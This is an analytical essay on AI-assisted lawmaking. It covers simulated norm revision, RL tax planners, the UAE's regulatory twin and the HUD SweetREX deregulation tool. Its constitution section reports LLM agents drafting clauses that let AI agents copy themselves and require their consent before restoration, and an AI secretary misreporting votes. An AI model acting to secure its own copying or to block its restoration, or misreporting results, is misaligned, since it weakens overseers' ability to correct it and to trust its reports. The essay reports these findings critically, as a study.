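A later method does without that estimate. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a prohibition with three parts: a condition, a forbidden act and a point at which the prohibition ends. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. An outside evaluator, human or automated, marks each recorded trip as good or bad. The software sees the marks but not the reasons for them. It generates variants of the rule and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, where

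accuracy = (good trips the rule permits + bad trips it forbids) / all trips.

The researchers called a trip good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams a second and it covered the 10 km in under 450 seconds, according to the study's extended abstract (2023). They ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly generated rule. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the rule.

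When the software could alter the rule freely, average accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.78. The researchers then revised the rules using three quarters of the trips and tested them on the rest, and accuracy was again 0.78. But on new trips, recorded with no rule in force, the revised rules scored only 0.59. The original rules scored 0.50 on those trips, the same as a coin toss, and a quarter of the revised rules scored 0.38 or less.

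The researchers blame overfitting, meaning the rules had adapted to peculiarities of the records used to build them. Testing on held-back trips did not reveal this because those trips came from the same drivers under the same old rule. A government could be misled in the same way if it tested a revised law on held-back records from when the old law was in force.

Even a rule with a perfect accuracy score may not work in practice, because accuracy measures how well the rule sorts past trips into good and bad, and drivers may behave differently once it applies to them. The records can also lead the software to propose the wrong change. Suppose a very strict limit causes a traffic jam and every driver obeys it. Every trip is then bad and none broke the rule, so the software can only propose a stricter limit when the road needs a looser one. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under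 different norms, or under none. For real law that would mean suspending a rule somewhere, so the software would still need pilot schemes.

### A tax schedule trained against taxpayers

Taxpayers can respond to a rule in many more ways than drivers on a ring road can, so in *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers together with a planner that sets the tax schedule. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a high score. Each worker's score is its own well-being after tax, which rises with how much it can consume and falls with how much it works. The planner's score is a measure of social welfare that the researchers chose.

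Training the planner and the workers together is hard because each side keeps changing the problem that the other is learning to solve. If the planner raises the top tax rate, high earners may work less, and the figures that favoured the rise no longer apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the researchers dealt with this by first training the workers under random taxes and adding the planner only after the workers had adapted.

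The researchers checked the planner on a very simple economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived the best tax schedule, and it found almost the same one. In more complex economies that run over many steps, the planner clearly beat the baseline policies on total well-being and on the trade-off between equality and productivity. It did so even though the workers had learned to game the tax, as a real worker might by shifting income out of a heavily taxed year.

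The first result is easier to trust because the answer was known in advance. The second depends on the economy the researchers built and, as the survey points out, on the welfare measure they picked. It also assumes that people have no responses outside the model. For example, if the model has no emigration, the planner can raise the top rate without causing any taxpayers to move abroad.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

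Koster and colleagues let the people subject to the rule supply part of the objective. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they had groups of people play a ten-round investment game. Players receive money, sometimes in unequal amounts, and each decides how much to put into a public fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

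People had already proposed several such rules. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same share, a libertarian rule pays players in proportion to what they put in, and a liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's payout on the fraction of their own money they put in. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell as the rounds went on, since a player who gives nothing still gets a full share.

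The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how real ones played and voted, then trained an AI system to find a rule that would win the most votes from these players. When they tried the rule on new people, it reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority of votes against rules designed by humans. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people played under both the AI's rule and a human-designed one before choosing. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups that disagree, later used a similar method.

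A majority can still vote to take a minority's share. Suppose one player has 10 coins and three have 4 each, everyone puts in everything, and the fund of 22 coins grows by 60% to 35.2. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| In proportion to contribution | 16.0 | 6.4 |
| Nothing for the richest player | 0 | 11.7 |

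If players vote on this one round and care only about their own payment, the last rule wins by three votes to one. In the next round the richest player keeps her money, so the fund holds only 12 coins. These grow to 19.2, and the other three players get 6.4 each, less than with equal shares. Over ten rounds, a rule trained to win votes may therefore do better by giving her a reasonable share.

But she is safe only because she has something to withhold. A few tenants whose homes the majority wants to demolish have no such leverage, and the same training would give them nothing unless the other voters happened to care about fairness. Constitutional rights protect such people, but a count of votes doesn't include those rights, so someone would have to impose them on the system as limits it can't trade away.

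### Taxpayers played by language models

The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation try to maximize a formula, but more recent simulations replace the formula with an LLM in the hope that it will behave more like a person. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is an LLM that receives an invented biography and its pre-tax income, then decides how much to work. Another LLM proposes changes to a tax schedule based on US federal brackets and learns from a record of earlier attempts in its prompt. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses an LLM as the tax planner and reports that it improved equality without much loss of productivity.

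These planners would be more useful if the simulated workers responded to tax as real ones do. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), LLM agents mind losses less than humans do and discount future rewards more heavily. Both differences matter for tax. Take a pension relief worth €100 in ten years. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year values it at €74 today, while someone who discounts at 10% values it at €39. A planner that learned from the second kind of worker could abolish the relief as useless, although real savers were relying on it. (The two rates are only for illustration.)

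Checking a simulation against known events can help. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year of work with a university's emergency preparedness team, which wanted to plan for a large gathering on campus. The simulation grew to 13,000 agents. The team distrusted it at first but came to trust it over repeated checking and redesign, and eventually used it in planning. The researchers advise starting with scenarios that people can verify.

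This is encouraging, though a team's trust is weaker evidence than a correct forecast. Forecasts about tax are also harder to check than forecasts about crowds. A university can watch people leave a stadium several times a year, but a country rarely changes its top tax rate, and other things change at the same time.

### AI agents that drafted constitutions

All these systems adjust rules whose general form people have already settled. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, gave LLM agents the more open task of writing a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each session, a single model played an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, a digital-rights expert and a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian character called the Hegemon. The debaters proposed articles separately, commented on the pooled, anonymous proposals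 and gave final arguments. The secretary then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on each clause. In April 2026, models from six families produced 40 constitutions with a total of 627 clauses.

Nobody put these constitutions into force, even in a simulation, so the experiment covers only proposing and a mock form of authorising. The two researchers sorted the clauses into themes and measured each clause's novelty by its distance from existing law. To measure this distance, they used a program that converts passages into lists of numbers, giving similar passages similar lists. The program compared each clause with the nearest passages in 187 national constitutions and three rights charters, and separately with five texts on digital rights and AI. The researchers acknowledge that a clause can score as novel merely because its vocabulary is unusual, so they also studied four topics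 closely.

The constitutions shared core provisions that a human lawyer would recognise, including due process and protection from arbitrary termination. A few clauses had no close precedent. The most unusual let an agent use at most 2% of its daily computing power to copy itself, and required 70% of designated agents to approve any copying beyond routine maintenance.

The constitutions were much weaker on institutions. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 specified who may do it, and 27 required due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to run it. Consent rules appeared in 35 of the 40 constitutions, and some required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version. No clause addressed whether that consent still binds the restored version. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the models extend familiar legal ideas to new situations but don't work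 out what those situations change.

The format may partly explain the missing adjudicator, as the researchers concede. The secretary had to fit everything into two to four short articles, and the average constitution has about 16 clauses, which leaves little space for courts and appeals. Several of the models were also small or cheap, such as Mistral Small, so a stronger model with more room might do better. The omission is still a useful warning for anyone who drafts an ordinance this way, because a clause promising a fair hearing can sound good even if nobody is required to hold one.

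The procedure had several faults. The digital-rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, against about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. The researchers attribute this to the order in which the program loaded the characters, which was alphabetical by file name, so the expert always proposed first. The expert was also the only regular debater who could consult a set of legal documents, which may account for some of the gap. In two of the six families, the Hegemon voted for every clause it was supposed to oppose. The secretary sometimes misreported the votes.

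The drafts' emphasis also depended on the model. One model family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and another only 12%. A legislature that asks a single AI system for a draft therefore also gets that system's priorities, and may not notice unless it asks a second system.

Humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 constitutions. The brief described them, at most, as visitors to a world that belonged to AI agents, and contained no request for rules about them. Ricaud and Galushko infer that anyone who wants human accountability in such a text has to request it in the brief. Whoever writes the brief therefore has much of the authority over the rules in this procedure, before any agent has proposed an article.

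### Between the simulator and the statute book

One reason to expect worse results outside a simulator is that the studies of fines assume the software detects every violation. Suppose a driver will pay up to €10 to break the speed limit and the fine is €100. She obeys in the simulator, but if real cameras catch one violation in fifty, the fine costs her €2 per trip on average, so she speeds. To deter her, the city would have to charge more than €500, which a court might find disproportionate.

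Real laws also have several purposes, which people disagree about. If researchers turned the yearly report on flammable goods into a game with one score, they would probably count the hours shops spend on it and leave out its possible value to the fire service. The software would then abolish the report, however good its learning algorithm was.

Simulated citizens don't protest, sue or vote out the council, so an algorithm can try five fines in a row on a simulated ring road without resistance. In a real city, drivers who paid the second fine would demand refunds when the third turned out to be lower, and the council might stop the experiment before the algorithm found a good fine.

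A government could still learn something from a simulator if it published the forecast before a pilot began and compared it with the results afterwards. It would need to do this for several rules before relying on the forecasts. Until then, simulators are better for rejecting rules than for approving them. For example, a city can reject the 15 km/h limit without a pilot, because the limit fails to meet its objective even when every driver obeys and the software detects everything.

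## The United Arab Emirates' plan for continuously updated law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, intends to continuously revise the law of the whole country with the help of AI. Its government is building a computer model of its laws and their application, which would track what each law does, propose amendments and forecast their effects. People would still approve every change. As of November 2026, the government was still developing the system, and officials had not named in their main announcements any law that was changed because the system proposed it.

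### From the Cabinet decision to November 2026

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its secretariat. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said the new system would follow the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest updates. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would also make the legislative process up to 70% faster by cutting the time for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

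AI researchers told the Financial Times that the plan went further than anything elsewhere, though details were scant. The newspaper's report, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *It’s happening, UAE edition* (2025), contrasted the plan with other governments' use of AI to summarise bills or improve services, but not to suggest changes to existing law. That contrast is less sharp now that San Francisco has passed an ordinance that grew out of an AI search of its code. Many people were astonished by the plan, according to Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's essay *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security. Sanders and Schneier were more optimistic but conceded that governments should disclose when AI has written legislation, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) notes.

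In May 2025 the Cabinet's secretariat explained its reasons for the plan to more than 120 officials. It said that the number of regulations had grown, that some duplicated or overlapped with others, and that keeping track of them all had become very hard. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) states the hope that lawmaking would take weeks instead of months.

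The fullest statement of the plan is a white paper that the government launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The secretariat produced it with Presight, an AI and data company, and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). At Davos, the secretary-general of the Cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, also said that the UAE had updated 90% of its federal legislation. Those updates came from an earlier reform programme, and *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes the AI system as still under development at the time.

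On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a second system, the Cabinet AI Adviser. In *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, Al Amir (2026) reported that 32 specialised AI assistants would analyse policies and legislation, estimate their impact, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on decisions.

Al Hammadi described the main system again in a speech in Dubai in November. She said the government hoped to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists during 2027, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan. The 70% figure was still an aim 19 months after the Cabinet first announced it.

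### How the system would handle one rule

The account below is based on official releases and lawyers' readings of the white paper. As an invented example of how the design works, suppose a federal law requires every trader to renew her licence by 31 January or pay a late fee, unless she has a reasonable excuse. A court has held that a stay in hospital is a reasonable excuse, but the ministry's website charges the fee to everyone who is late.

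The first component is a map that links each law to the court rulings, official procedures and public services that depend on it. It would show, for example, when a law and a ruling agree but a government website differs from both. A lawyer who reads only legal texts would miss this discrepancy, as would a programmer who maintains the website. The map is meant to cover federal law, the laws of the individual emirates and those of the financial free zones, which have their own rules and courts.

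The white paper's regulatory digital twin adds live information to the map. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of an object, such as a jet engine, that is kept up to date with sensor data. The UAE's version would be a continuously updated model of its laws and their application, so it would include how many traders renew late and how many pay the fee. Officials could use it to check which laws apply to a situation or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons that quotes the white paper, adds that the twin should reveal gaps, conflicts and redundancies that are hard to find by ordinary means.

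An AI system would then draft an amendment within parameters that people set. The ministry might tell it to clarify only the excuse and leave the date and the fee unchanged. The system could propose that a trader who was in hospital on 31 January owes nothing, and simulate how much revenue the ministry would lose. An authorized person would accept, change or reject the text.

In a more unusual next step, the secretariat wants to connect laws directly to government databases to enforce them immediately and make compliance automatic. In the example, the system would use the hospital's records to cancel the fee before the trader knew she owed it. That would spare many people an appeal. But a trader who spent January at home nursing a dying parent would have no hospital record, and the same system would charge her just as quickly.

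Finally, the system would check the amended law against measures chosen in advance, such as the share of traders who renew on time. Policymakers could respond with "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments". As Pinsent Masons describe it, people use the results to decide what to do, which puts the plan on the third rung of the scale, where software drafts changes. If the software made the local adjustments itself, the plan would move to the fourth rung. Unlike legal dynamism, the plan doesn't seem to include published limits on such adjustments.

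A dependable map of the law would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. Marie Chowdhry, a Pinsent Masons lawyer in Dubai, expects businesses to face faster regulatory changes and closer supervision. A company subject to a rule that changed last week would want to know which version is in force.

### Which points are critical

The white paper's main safeguard is a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, in which AI assists legislators without replacing them and humans decide "at every critical point from data to decision" (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). Chowdhry takes this to imply separate permissions for different roles, audit trails and off switches.

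The strength of the rule depends on which points are listed as critical. The list surely includes approving the final text, but it may not include choosing the measure the system uses to judge a law. That choice matters here as much as the weight on accidents does in the dynamic speed limit. A system may well propose a higher late fee if it judges the fee by how many traders renew on time, but it may propose a lower one if it looks at how many small shops close. If the government treats the choice of measure as technical set-up, a programmer will make it months before the minister sees a draft.

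Requiring the minister's approval also doesn't help when the system fails to propose a needed change. If the late fee ruins street traders who are missing from the data because they have no licence number, the minister will have no proposal to approve or reject until one of them complains.

The plan's default looks safer. The secretariat says that human legislators will approve and issue regulations, so the old law presumably stays in force if nobody acts on a proposal. This protects people from amendments taking effect without approval, but it doesn't help those harmed by the old law.

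It is less clear what happens if officials skip the review, because the white paper is not legally binding. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025), a practising lawyer's reading of the plan, appeared in October 2025, before the white paper. It recommended writing into law that AI only assists and that human review is compulsory at each gate. It also recommended regular audits of the models and data, with independent oversight. The UAE still had no comprehensive AI statute in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Without a binding rule, a person who suspected that a minister had signed an amendment without reading it would struggle to challenge the amendment legally on that ground.

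### The time left for reading

The government has not said what baseline the 70% saving is measured from. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulation now takes 20 weeks: ten for research and drafting, six for comments from other ministries and four for the Cabinet. A 70% cut would leave six weeks. Even if AI reduced research and drafting to one week, the ministries and the Cabinet would have to do in five weeks what now takes them ten.

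Some of that time is surely waste, such as when a file waits on a desk. But during some of it, an official in another ministry reads the draft and remembers why the old rule was there. According to Pinsent Masons, one of the white paper's principles is to put "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". That principle is sensible, but it fits poorly with a headline target for speed. A target for the number of amendments that later need correcting would fit it better.

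Faster drafting could also increase the number of amendments ministers have to consider. If each regulation takes 30% of the time it used to and the staff stays the same size, a Cabinet that received three amendments at a meeting could receive ten. This may be part of the appeal of an AI adviser that reads legislation for ministers.

Whether the adviser helps depends on how independent it is of the drafting system. Suppose each system overlooks one in ten of the conflicts between a new law and the existing ones. If their misses are statistically independent, only about one conflict in 100 gets past both. If both use the same map, and the map lacks the relevant link, the adviser misses the same conflicts as the drafting system, and one in ten still gets past both. The minister may then find the systems' agreement more reassuring than she should. It isn't clear from the announcement whether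 the two systems share models or data. An adviser that worked from separate data would probably be a better check than a more capable one that didn't.

### What has been tried

Despite its place in the Davos speech, the earlier reform programme gives some reason to doubt the need for the system. The UAE updated 90% of its federal legislation before the system was ready, so slow drafting can't have been an insurmountable obstacle. A defender could fairly reply that laws updated in a one-off campaign start going out of date as soon as it ends, and that keeping them current requires a continuous process.

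The secretariat could also use the programme to test the AI system by giving it the old laws, asking it for amendments, and comparing these with the ones officials actually made. The comparison would be fair only if the system had never seen the later versions, because an LLM trained on them could reproduce them from memory and appear much better at proposing amendments than it is.

The UAE already has one working way to learn about a rule before adopting it that doesn't depend on AI drafting. RegLab, a federal scheme, tests new technologies and business models where existing regulations block them or don't cover them. Al Hammadi said in November that self-driving vehicles were operating commercially after successful tests there, and that a Cabinet resolution to regulate them was being prepared. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) reports that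 she stressed practical trials as a source of evidence about legislative options. Trials on real roads can reveal things that would only be assumptions in a twin. They also take longer, and the government will be more tempted to skip them the more it trusts the twin.

### Law that a computer can calculate

The twin needs law that software can read in order to find conflicts, but forecasting the cost of a new benefit requires law that software can calculate, which is much harder to produce. Both count as machine-readable law. McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, place tools for machine-readable law on a spectrum with three stages. In the first, publishers add markup that labels each section, date and cross-reference. In the second, drafters can write code alongside a law and check its logic. The third consists of special languages and laws written for computers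 from the start.

The linked map needs only the first stage. An LLM can read unlabelled text, but it may not identify which version applied when. If the late fee rose from 500 to 700 dirhams on 1 March, a trader who was late in February owes 500, and a date label shows which fee applies.

Forecasting the effect of an amendment requires at least the second stage. Publishing official rules in a form that computers can execute is called rules as code, and France has two good examples of tools for this. OpenFisca is open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits. It stores formulas separately from figures such as rates and thresholds, and records when each figure applied. An analyst can change a formula and apply the old and new versions to the same households. Staff of the French National Assembly used OpenFisca to build LexImpact, which lets members estimate an amendment's effects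 before they vote.

Take an invented family benefit of €140 a month. A family gets it if its monthly income is at most €3,000 and gets nothing above that. An amendment would remove the sudden loss by reducing the benefit by 20 cents for each euro above €3,000:

benefit = 140 − 0.2 × (income − 3,000), but never less than 0 or more than 140.

| Monthly income | Families | Benefit now | Benefit under the amendment | Extra cost per month |
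|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,900 | 50,000 | €140 | €140 | €0 |
| €3,100 | 4,000 | €0 | €120 | €480,000 |
| €3,600 | 6,000 | €0 | €20 | €120,000 |

The amendment costs €600,000 a month, or €7.2 million a year, and 10,000 families gain. Before voting, a legislator can see these figures, check which families gain, and try 30 cents instead of 20.

The calculation assumes that nobody's income changes. Under the old rule, a mother earning €2,950 lost €140 of benefit if she took €100 of overtime, so she may have turned the overtime down. Under the new rule, she loses €10 and may accept it. The software leaves out such changes unless an economist adds an assumption about how people respond, and the forecast then depends on that assumption as much as on the law.

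Catala, a programming language that French computer scientists developed with lawyers, deals with a different problem. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. In Catala, programmers write the code for each article directly beneath its text, and they can write exceptions separately instead of restructuring the general rule to include them. Suppose the income limit for a benefit is €3,000, but €3,500 for single parents and €3,800 for families on remote islands. The statute doesn't specify the limit for a single parent on an island. If the programmers haven't ranked the two exceptions, the program stops and reports a conflict when it reaches such a family. It can't determine what the legislature intended, but it can reveal the gap before anyone on an island applies for the benefit.

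### Why "reasonable" resists code

The trader's late fee is harder to code than the family benefit because it has an exception for a reasonable excuse. A programmer could get the program to run by replacing that phrase with a list of hospital stays, bereavements and website failures, but this would change the law. A trader whose office flooded, for example, would lose an argument that the old wording allowed. Writing such a list may be a good idea, but it's a legislative decision rather than a translation.

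The programmer could instead leave a blank for an official to fill in. This preserves the meaning, but the twin then can't calculate who owes the fee and can only estimate from past cases. If 2,000 traders offered excuses last year and officials accepted 30% of them, it might forecast 600 waivers for next year. That forecast is good enough for the ministry's budget, but it doesn't help decide whether a flood is an excuse, because it predicts what officials will do, and they could be wrong.

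A twin of a country's entire law will contain many such phrases. It will be most reliable on taxes, fees, deadlines and benefits, and much less so on negligence, good faith or public morals. Officials who use it may gradually come to favour the kind of rule it handles well. A ministry choosing between "keep the premises reasonably clean" and "wash the floor twice a day" will get a useful cost estimate only for the second, which will make that rule easier to defend in a meeting.

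LLMs could take over much of the coding, which would otherwise occupy lawyers and programmers for years, but they could produce a program that runs smoothly and is slightly wrong. Suppose an LLM codes the original family benefit and writes "less than €3,000" where the statute has "at most €3,000". Every family gets the right amount except those earning exactly €3,000, who lose €140 a month. If a tester tries 1,000 whole-euro incomes picked at random between €2,000 and €4,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of them is €3,000 and the tester will miss the error. Plenty of real families may earn exactly €3,000, because employers often set round salaries.

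A tester who has read the statute would try €3,000 first. The same LLM shouldn't write both the code and the tests, because if it misreads the statute when writing the code, it will probably repeat the mistake in the tests, and the faulty code will pass.

### Rule by the government's own reading

McBride and Diver see more at stake than mistakes in translation. Their study comes from COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, and builds on the work of the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. She traces modern law to the technology of text. Writing, and later printing, let lawmakers bind distant people they would never meet. Those people had to interpret the text, so a profession of interpreters arose. The interpreters disagreed, so somebody had to settle their disputes, and this led to checks that apply even to the government. Hildebrandt contrasts this with "rule by law",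 in which governments "enforce their own interpretation of the norms they issue".

On this view, people can contest a law partly because natural language is flexible. A trader can argue that "reasonable excuse" covers a flood, and a judge can side with her against the ministry. If the ministry's software already excludes floods, the ministry's interpretation takes effect first, and the trader has to find someone with the power to undo it.

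The objection is strongest against the direct connection between laws and government databases, because the government would write the rule, interpret it in code and apply it in one step. It is weaker against the other stages. Labels on sections and dates barely affect interpretation, and a simulation that ministers read before a vote affects it only slightly more.

Supporters of rules as code reasonably reply that governments have always applied their own reading of the law first, whenever a clerk charged a fee, and that the clerk's reading was often an unwritten habit. Published code, they say, would at least show people what the government thinks the law means. McBride and Diver are unconvinced, and call human-readable code a "mirage". The trader's case suggests they might be right. She could read in the code that a flood is not a listed excuse, but she might not learn whether anyone had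 considered floods or what would change their mind. A court judgment would normally give her the reasons.

### Who can object to a proposal

In San Francisco, supervisors who didn't understand an AI-assisted ordinance delayed the vote by two weeks, and four of them voted against it. Legislators in the UAE have much less power. The executive makes most federal law, often by decree-law, which needs no prior vote in a legislature. The country's 2021 personal data law, for example, is a decree-law. The Federal National Council, an assembly with both elected and appointed members, debates bills but can't ultimately block them.

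The Cabinet therefore set up the office that will propose amendments. The Cabinet will also approve many of those amendments itself, and it probably decides how to measure success. At Davos, Al Hammadi insisted that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The plan can fully meet that standard without giving authority to any more people. In the UAE, the system is more likely to give the executive better information than its potential critics have, whereas in countries with strong legislatures, people worry that AI will take decisions away from the legislature.

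Ordinary people contribute to the system as a source of data, since it is to take in public sentiment alongside court rulings and service records. Measuring sentiment is a poor substitute for hearing objections. Suppose 9,000 people praise a faster licence service online and 40 complain that it rejects documents in their language. The service would score 99.6% approval, but an official would still need to read the 40 complaints. Under US notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency must answer a significant objection even if only one person makes it.

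In her November speech, Al Hammadi did discuss a right to object, using the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said that the applicant must receive fair treatment, know which body is responsible and be able to challenge a mistaken or biased decision. This protection is valuable and will matter more as the government pursues its target, set in April 2026, of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. But it protects the applicant only against a bad decision under the rule. If the agent correctly applies an unfair rule, the applicant has no mistake to challenge.

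The government could fill this gap with fairly little extra work. The system is already supposed to produce analytical reports for each decision, so the secretariat could publish every proposed amendment with its evidence and its measure of success, and wait a month for replies. Opening the system to lawyers in 2027 would help much more if they can see pending proposals than if they can only search existing law. An audit trail that only the Cabinet can read would mostly help the Cabinet. Outsiders now see little of how a ministry arrives at a draft, and a public audit trail could show them more than they have ever seen.

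### The companies that help to build it

Presight belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Presight (2026) describes the white paper as the product of a partnership with the government. PwC describes a broader role for itself. Its senior partner in the Middle East called the firm the "strategic partner" and said it was helping to design a system linking laws, outcomes and public services. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* adds that the firm's legal arm co-wrote the white paper. Presight and PwC are among the parties that describe the plan most warmly, and both stand to earn money from it, which is a reason to wait for independent results.

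Early coverage by PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, suggested that the system might reduce the government's reliance on outside legal consultants. It could easily make the government more dependent on outside firms instead. A ministry can switch consultants if it dislikes a memo, but replacing the company that maintains a model of all the country's laws would be slow and risky, and would get harder with each year of new links and corrections.

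PwC also advises businesses on tax and law, including businesses that will be subject to the amended rules. An adviser who knew that the system reopens a filing rule once 5% of companies miss the deadline could tell clients how close the figure was, and perhaps how to push it past 5%. Nothing suggests that PwC has done this, and professional firms routinely separate teams to prevent it. Still, the government could remove the doubt by publishing the measures to everyone at the same time.

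The contracts will also decide who may change the code, who may inspect it, and whether the government can take it to another supplier. If a trader challenges a late fee and the judge asks why the system didn't accept a flood as an excuse, the ministry will need the right to inspect the code to find out.

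## The SweetREX tool for deleting US federal housing rules

In spring 2025, a team at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began using AI to find federal housing regulations to delete. The team belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to shrink the government and which Elon Musk led at first. The team's tool, SweetREX, is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. In slides, the team called it an "AI solution for regulation extermination".

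Outsiders can study this tool more closely than the UAE's because they have the forms that staff filled in. Democracy Forward, a nonprofit legal organisation, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records. The request also produced HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, a set of instructions and slides that describes each step from the first search to the final rule.

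SweetREX is at the third level of the scale, where software drafts changes for people to approve. It also sorts the public's objections to a repeal and drafts the government's answers. But the revision loop lacks a proper first step, because the tool reads a rule and the statutes behind it but has no records of the rule's effects.

### One section of a regulation in the spreadsheet

Each row of the SweetREX spreadsheet covers one section of a regulation. A slide uses § 7501.104 of HUD's ethics rules as an example, which bars HUD employees from holding certain investments. An employee generally can't own an apartment whose tenant receives a federal rent subsidy, presumably because she might influence payments that end up with her. But she may keep an apartment that she inherits with a subsidised tenant already living in it. The slide doesn't give the tool's verdict on this section, so the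 description below of how the tool processes it is hypothetical.

Federal regulations cite the legal authorities they rest on. The program first follows the section's citations to the official website of the US Code, the compiled statutes of Congress, and attaches the text. This is a good precaution against invented law. But HUD's ethics rules also cite two executive orders, and the slide lists no source for those. A model given only the statutes might correctly find that Congress never told HUD to ban such apartments, but miss an instruction from the president.

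The model then writes YES or NO in a column headed "Statutorily Required" and explains its answer. In sections it would keep, it also marks individual clauses for deletion.

A statute can allow a rule without requiring it. Congress often creates a programme and leaves the department to work out the details, such as how a landlord proves that a boiler is safe. The correct answer to "Does the statute require this?" is NO for many of those details, even when they are lawful and useful.

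DOGE expected the tool to answer NO often. Slides dated 1 July 2025, which the Washington Post obtained, estimate that statutes require 38% of all federal regulations, that agencies need another 12% that no statute requires, and that the remaining 50% are neither required nor needed. The blogger JL (2025) reproduces the Post's report in *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government*. If the tool answers NO for every regulation that no statute requires, it flags 62% of all regulations, and staff have to overrule almost one NO in five to keep the ones their agencies need.

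Staff also have to catch the tool's legal mistakes. A HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had misread the language and wrongly flagged a regulation as going beyond its statute.

### What the reviewer has to write

A reviewer answers the finding with AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE removes the section from the exercise, for example because another rulemaking already covers it. The instructions describe the proposed deletions as "the default case". Reviewers who disagree are asked to explain why, and how much they have to explain depends on which way they disagree.

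| The tool's finding | What the reviewer wants | Answer | Reasons the form asks for | Must the reviewer then look for clauses to delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Delete | AGREE | None | No |
| Not required | Keep | DISAGREE | Three to four sentences | Yes |
| Required | Keep | AGREE | None | Yes |
| Required | Delete | DISAGREE | About one sentence | No |

Deleting a section always takes less work than keeping it. A reviewer who wants to keep the ethics section after a NO has to write a paragraph about why it is essential, then check which of its clauses could be deleted anyway. To delete it, she picks one word from a menu and fills in some administrative columns. She has to give a one-sentence reason for a deletion only when the tool thinks Congress requires the section, which is where a careful process would ask for the most explanation.

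Three sentences aren't many, but reviewers had a lot of rows. The July slides claimed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. HUD hasn't said how many people took part, but ten people doing nothing else for ten eight-hour days would have had about 44 minutes for each section, including the time to read it, read the statute and find out who uses the rule. If the tool flagged 62% of the sections and the reviewers wanted to keep a third of those, they would also have had to write some 670 to 890 sentences. Even without automation bias, a tired reviewer will probably keep only the rules she feels strongly about.

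There is a decent argument for asking officials to give reasons for keeping a rule. A defender could say that voters elected a president who promised to deregulate, that rules pile up because nobody has to justify them, and that an official who can't defend a rule in four sentences may not have a good reason for it. But this doesn't explain why a deletion that contradicts the tool's own legal finding needs only one sentence.

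Scott Langmack, who worked on the project at HUD, emailed an earlier copy of the instructions in May and June (Langmack 2025). It had the same default and the same unequal reasons, so the imbalance wasn't a slip in one draft. The later version adds columns for small wording changes, but only those that a deletion makes necessary. If a rule needs a substantial rewrite, the reviewer marks it for a separate process "as a last resort". The form would therefore have worked badly for the shop report on flammable goods if the right remedy was to send the reports to the fire service.

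Two further columns record whether the policy and legal reviews are complete. They help staff keep track, but according to the guide, the AI application doesn't refer to them. The software will apparently draft a repeal even if both are marked NO, so the process relies on whoever uploads the spreadsheet to hold back rules whose reviews are incomplete.

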